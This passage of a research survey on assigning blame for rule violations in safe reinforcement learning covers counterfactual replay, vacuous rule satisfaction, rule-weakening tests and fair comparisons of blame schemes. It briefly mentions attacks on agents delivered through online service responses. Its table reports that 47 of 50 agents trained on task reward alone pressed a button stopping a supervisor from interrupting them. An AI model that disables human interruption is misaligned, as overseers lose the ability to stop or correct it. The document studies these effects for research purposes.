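Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In one of their examples, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks on a set of agents arrived through responses from online services rather than through local files. Since 84.6 per cent of the labelled test tasks delivered their attacks that way, the figure mostly reflects the design of the benchmark rather than a weakness in how agents treat such responses.

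They want researchers to restore the agent's situation partway through a run, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also want evidence that the restored situation behaves like the original, because they found that restoring it is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 situations from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

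The saved files did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed every difference between the restored copies and the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the problem, because five restored copies of the same situation always agreed. The final score did not change in any of the 24 situations, so it is unclear how often such errors would change a conclusion about blame.

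The standard of proof matters too. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. When later steps depend on chance, trying more replacements makes it more likely that an irrelevant step will be blamed. If runs from such a step succeed by luck one time in five, trying five replacements will wrongly identify it as a cause 67 per cent of the time. *DoVer* (2025) tests each diagnosis by editing the suspected step and comparing the new run's success and progress with the original's. Repeating the run without the edit would show how much of any improvement was luck.

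Even a reliable result isn't enough to decide which action to penalize, because changing a blameless action, such as normal heat at 70, can also prevent a violation.

### Obeying a rule by avoiding it

Trained agents with no violations can still differ in important ways, though counting violations seems the most direct test. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) studies agents that satisfy a rule without ever having to do what it requires.

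The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Bacchiani marks two squares as "act" and "reset" and sets this rule:

$$\text{eventually goal} \;\wedge\; \text{always not hole} \;\wedge\; \text{always}\,(\text{act} \rightarrow \text{eventually reset})$$

One eight-move path to the goal visits "act" and then "reset", while another of the same length avoids "act". Both satisfy the rule and earn the same reward, but an agent that takes the second path gives no evidence that it would ever reset. Logicians say such a path satisfies the last condition vacuously.

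To detect this, Bacchiani makes one part of the rule impossible to fulfil and checks whether successful runs still pass. If "reset" can never happen, the last condition becomes "never visit act". The path that avoids "act" still passes, so "reset" played no role in its success. For a rule $\varphi$, a part $\psi$ and a policy $\pi$, the conditional vacuity score is

$$V_\psi(\pi) = P\big(\text{run satisfies } \varphi \text{ with } \psi \text{ made impossible} \;\big|\; \text{run satisfies } \varphi\big)$$

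A score of 0 means that every successful run depended on that part of the rule, and a score of 1 means that none did. A policy that never satisfies the rule has no score.

The heater's rule has the same form, since a hot reading must be followed by a cool one within the next two readings. An agent trained by blaming a2 never produces a hot reading, so its score is 1. An agent trained by blaming a3 still chooses high heat at 74 in one episode out of six and then cools. If it stays below 80 in the other five, its score is 5/6.

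Neither agent breaks the rule. But if a fault brought the machine to 83 degrees, the agent trained by blaming a3 would cool it. The other agent learned nothing about 83 degrees, so it would still choose high heat 60 per cent of the time and break the rule.

The environment can force an agent to score high. If no route to the goal passed through "act", for example, every successful policy would score 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates the environmental floor, the lowest score a policy can get while satisfying the rule at least as often as a chosen minimum. On FrozenLake the floor is 0, so agents that avoid "act" had an alternative.

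Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents with three rewards, using 50 runs for each: the ordinary task reward, a single reward at the end for satisfying the rule, and that final reward with potential-based shaping added. Bacchiani then compared each agent's vacuity score with the average for other agents that had almost the same satisfaction rate and task reward. Agents trained with only the final reward scored 0.24 higher than their matches, those with shaping scored 0.17 lower, and those with the task reward showed no clear difference. The training reward therefore affected how agents satisfied the rule, even when their satisfaction rates and task rewards were nearly equal.

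Other environments gave different results, which Bacchiani sorts into six regimes:

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful agents rely on part of a rule to different degrees, depending on the training reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | Part of the rule plays the same role under every training reward | All taxi agents avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit |
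| Attenuation | The role varies between agents, but not with the training reward | Agents in an office collected coffee and mail in different orders under all three rewards |
| Trade-off | The task reward and the rule favour different policies | With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents pressed a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting them. With the other rewards, none did |
| Learnability or stability split | Only some rewards reliably lead to a policy that satisfies the rule | On a grid with bombs, shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs, and the other rewards in none |
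| Ablation hazard | Weakening the rule and retraining is not a valid test | Most parts of 173 published specifications |

FrozenLake is the only example of matched excess. The result held when Bacchiani changed the size of the reward, the learning settings and the algorithm. All the environments are small enough to calculate the scores and floors exactly, but in larger ones a researcher would have to estimate them from samples.

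### Weakening a rule and retraining

A researcher might test whether part of a rule influenced training by weakening that part, training a new agent and comparing the two agents. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong rule also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the strong rule with certainty. That policy also satisfies the weak rule with certainty, so it is optimal under both rules if the reward depends only on satisfying the rule. It remains optimal under both with Bacchiani's shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

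For the heater, the designer might change the rule from "never three hot readings in a row" to "never four". An agent that always cools at 83 is optimal under both rules. If training under each rule produces this agent, the change seems to have had no effect. If the two runs produce different agents, the rule change may not be the cause, because the learner may have picked different policies that are each optimal under both rules.

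Bacchiani also examined 173 specifications from earlier work, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from research on reward machines. Together they contain 4,526 parts that a researcher could weaken. For 3,482 of these, weakening the part produced the same formula as weakening a different part, so an effect could not be traced to either one. A second problem affected 1,297 parts, including some of the 3,482, because the rule cannot hold unless they do. Only 631 parts, or 14 per cent, passed the checks on the formulas, and the theorem can still apply to those. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures measure how often the test would be unsuitable, not how often researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from it.

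The corrected experiment uses two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to visit "act" and 50 to avoid it, with the same task reward available to both groups. Every agent met its objective. The squares the two groups visited differed by 0.618 on a standard statistical measure, far above the 0.026 that chance could explain. This is to be expected, since the objectives require opposite behaviour. The result confirms that the method can detect an influence on training, but it doesn't measure the influence of the "reset" condition.

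### When two schemes share the same optimal policies

The theorem also matters when comparing ways of assigning blame. Without discounting, return-equivalent redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the potential is zero at the end. If agents trained with two such schemes behave differently, the difference must come from limited data, errors in the neural network's estimates, exploration, or an arbitrary choice between equally good policies, rather than from the goal of training.

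These effects can be large. In Bacchiani's grid with bombs, the final reward and the shaped reward have the same optimal policies, but every agent learned to satisfy the rule within 3,000 episodes with the shaped reward, while none did even after two million with the final reward alone.

The agent's starting estimates can matter just as much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent learning on a 25-by-25 grid with potentials set to the true optimal values. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0 or 0.01. When they were 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. High estimates made it try every action, and low ones made it stick with whichever poor action it tried first. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) likewise attributes the practical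 benefits of shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting estimates. The results of an experiment with only one set of starting estimates may therefore reflect those estimates more than how well blame was placed.

Other schemes, such as robustness rewards, change the goal. Comparing them requires a measure that none of the agents trained on. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used a separate score based on which of the task's requirements each agent met.

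### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of blame-assignment schemes would vary only where each one places blame and keep the learning algorithm, data, training budget and information about violations the same.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, show why the algorithm has to stay the same when comparing ways of assigning blame. They trained teams of agents that share one safety constraint. SafeDiSTL divides each cost among the agents according to how strongly each one's action affects the robustness score, and they compared this with an equal division. In one task, four agents had to cross an area with obstacles while staying within communication range. With equal blame and a cost at every step, the teams stayed in range in 90 per cent of episodes. Changing only the method of adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ lowered this to 12 per cent. SafeDiSTL's division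 reached 55 per cent, so if the blame and the adjustment method had changed together, it would have been impossible to tell which caused the difference.

Giving every method the same information is harder, because a monitor needs the written rule, redistribution needs only labels, and counterfactual methods may need a simulator. One solution is to generate all the labels from the same written rule and count every replayed step towards the training budget.

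The comparison also needs several training runs for each scheme. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) compared agents trained with and without step-level credit, using the same final check for both. In all three runs with step-level credit, the agent still handled a high-risk case that the original model could handle. In one of the three runs without it, the agent no longer could. The test had only two high-risk cases, so this difference could easily be chance.

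Reporting only the best run favours methods whose results vary widely between runs, since their best run can look good even when their average is poor. Gelo and colleagues selected policies this way, training several with each method and testing the one with the fewest violations.

An evaluation should count violations and task successes separately, and also count the episodes that are both safe and successful. In another SafeDiSTL task, a team had to carry a package past an obstacle. One version that assigned blame equally kept the package clear of the obstacle in 74 per cent of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5 per cent. SafeDiSTL kept it clear in 82 per cent, reached the goal in 42 per cent and did both in 36 per cent.

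A violation rate also leaves out when the violation happened and what followed. Two heater agents might each break the rule in one episode out of ten, but one then cools the machine to 78 degrees while the other keeps heating it past 100. Recording the step of the violation and the number of hot readings after it would distinguish them. SafeDiSTL's traffic task includes a similar measure, the time a central road network spends over its limit. Equal and unequal blame both reduced this time to less than 1 per cent of its level without constraints, and the version with equal blame completed more trips.

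If the agent learns on real equipment, violations during training count too. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a task that limits the speed of a simulated humanoid. All the methods met the cost limit by the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

Finally, some test episodes should begin in a dangerous state, such as the heater at 83 degrees. An agent that normally avoids such states then has to show how it would respond.

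### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have trained the same learner with all five ways of placing blame. The closest ones each compare a few:

| Study | What it compares | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gelo and colleagues | A cost at the violation, a classifier's costs and redistributed costs | The rules concern single moments |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Rewards from a monitor and from robustness | The agents' memory differed as well |
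| Bacchiani | A final reward, with and without shaping | Very small environments |
| SafeDiSTL | Equal and unequal blame within a team | It divides blame among agents, not over time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Blame for whole attempts, for repeated situations and for diagnosed errors | It measures task success, not safety |

Ranking their results together would mean comparing figures from different tasks and learning algorithms. In SafeDiSTL's navigation task, changing only how $\lambda$ was adjusted shifted the share of safe episodes by 78 percentage points, so such a ranking could easily reflect differences between the algorithms instead of how well blame was placed.
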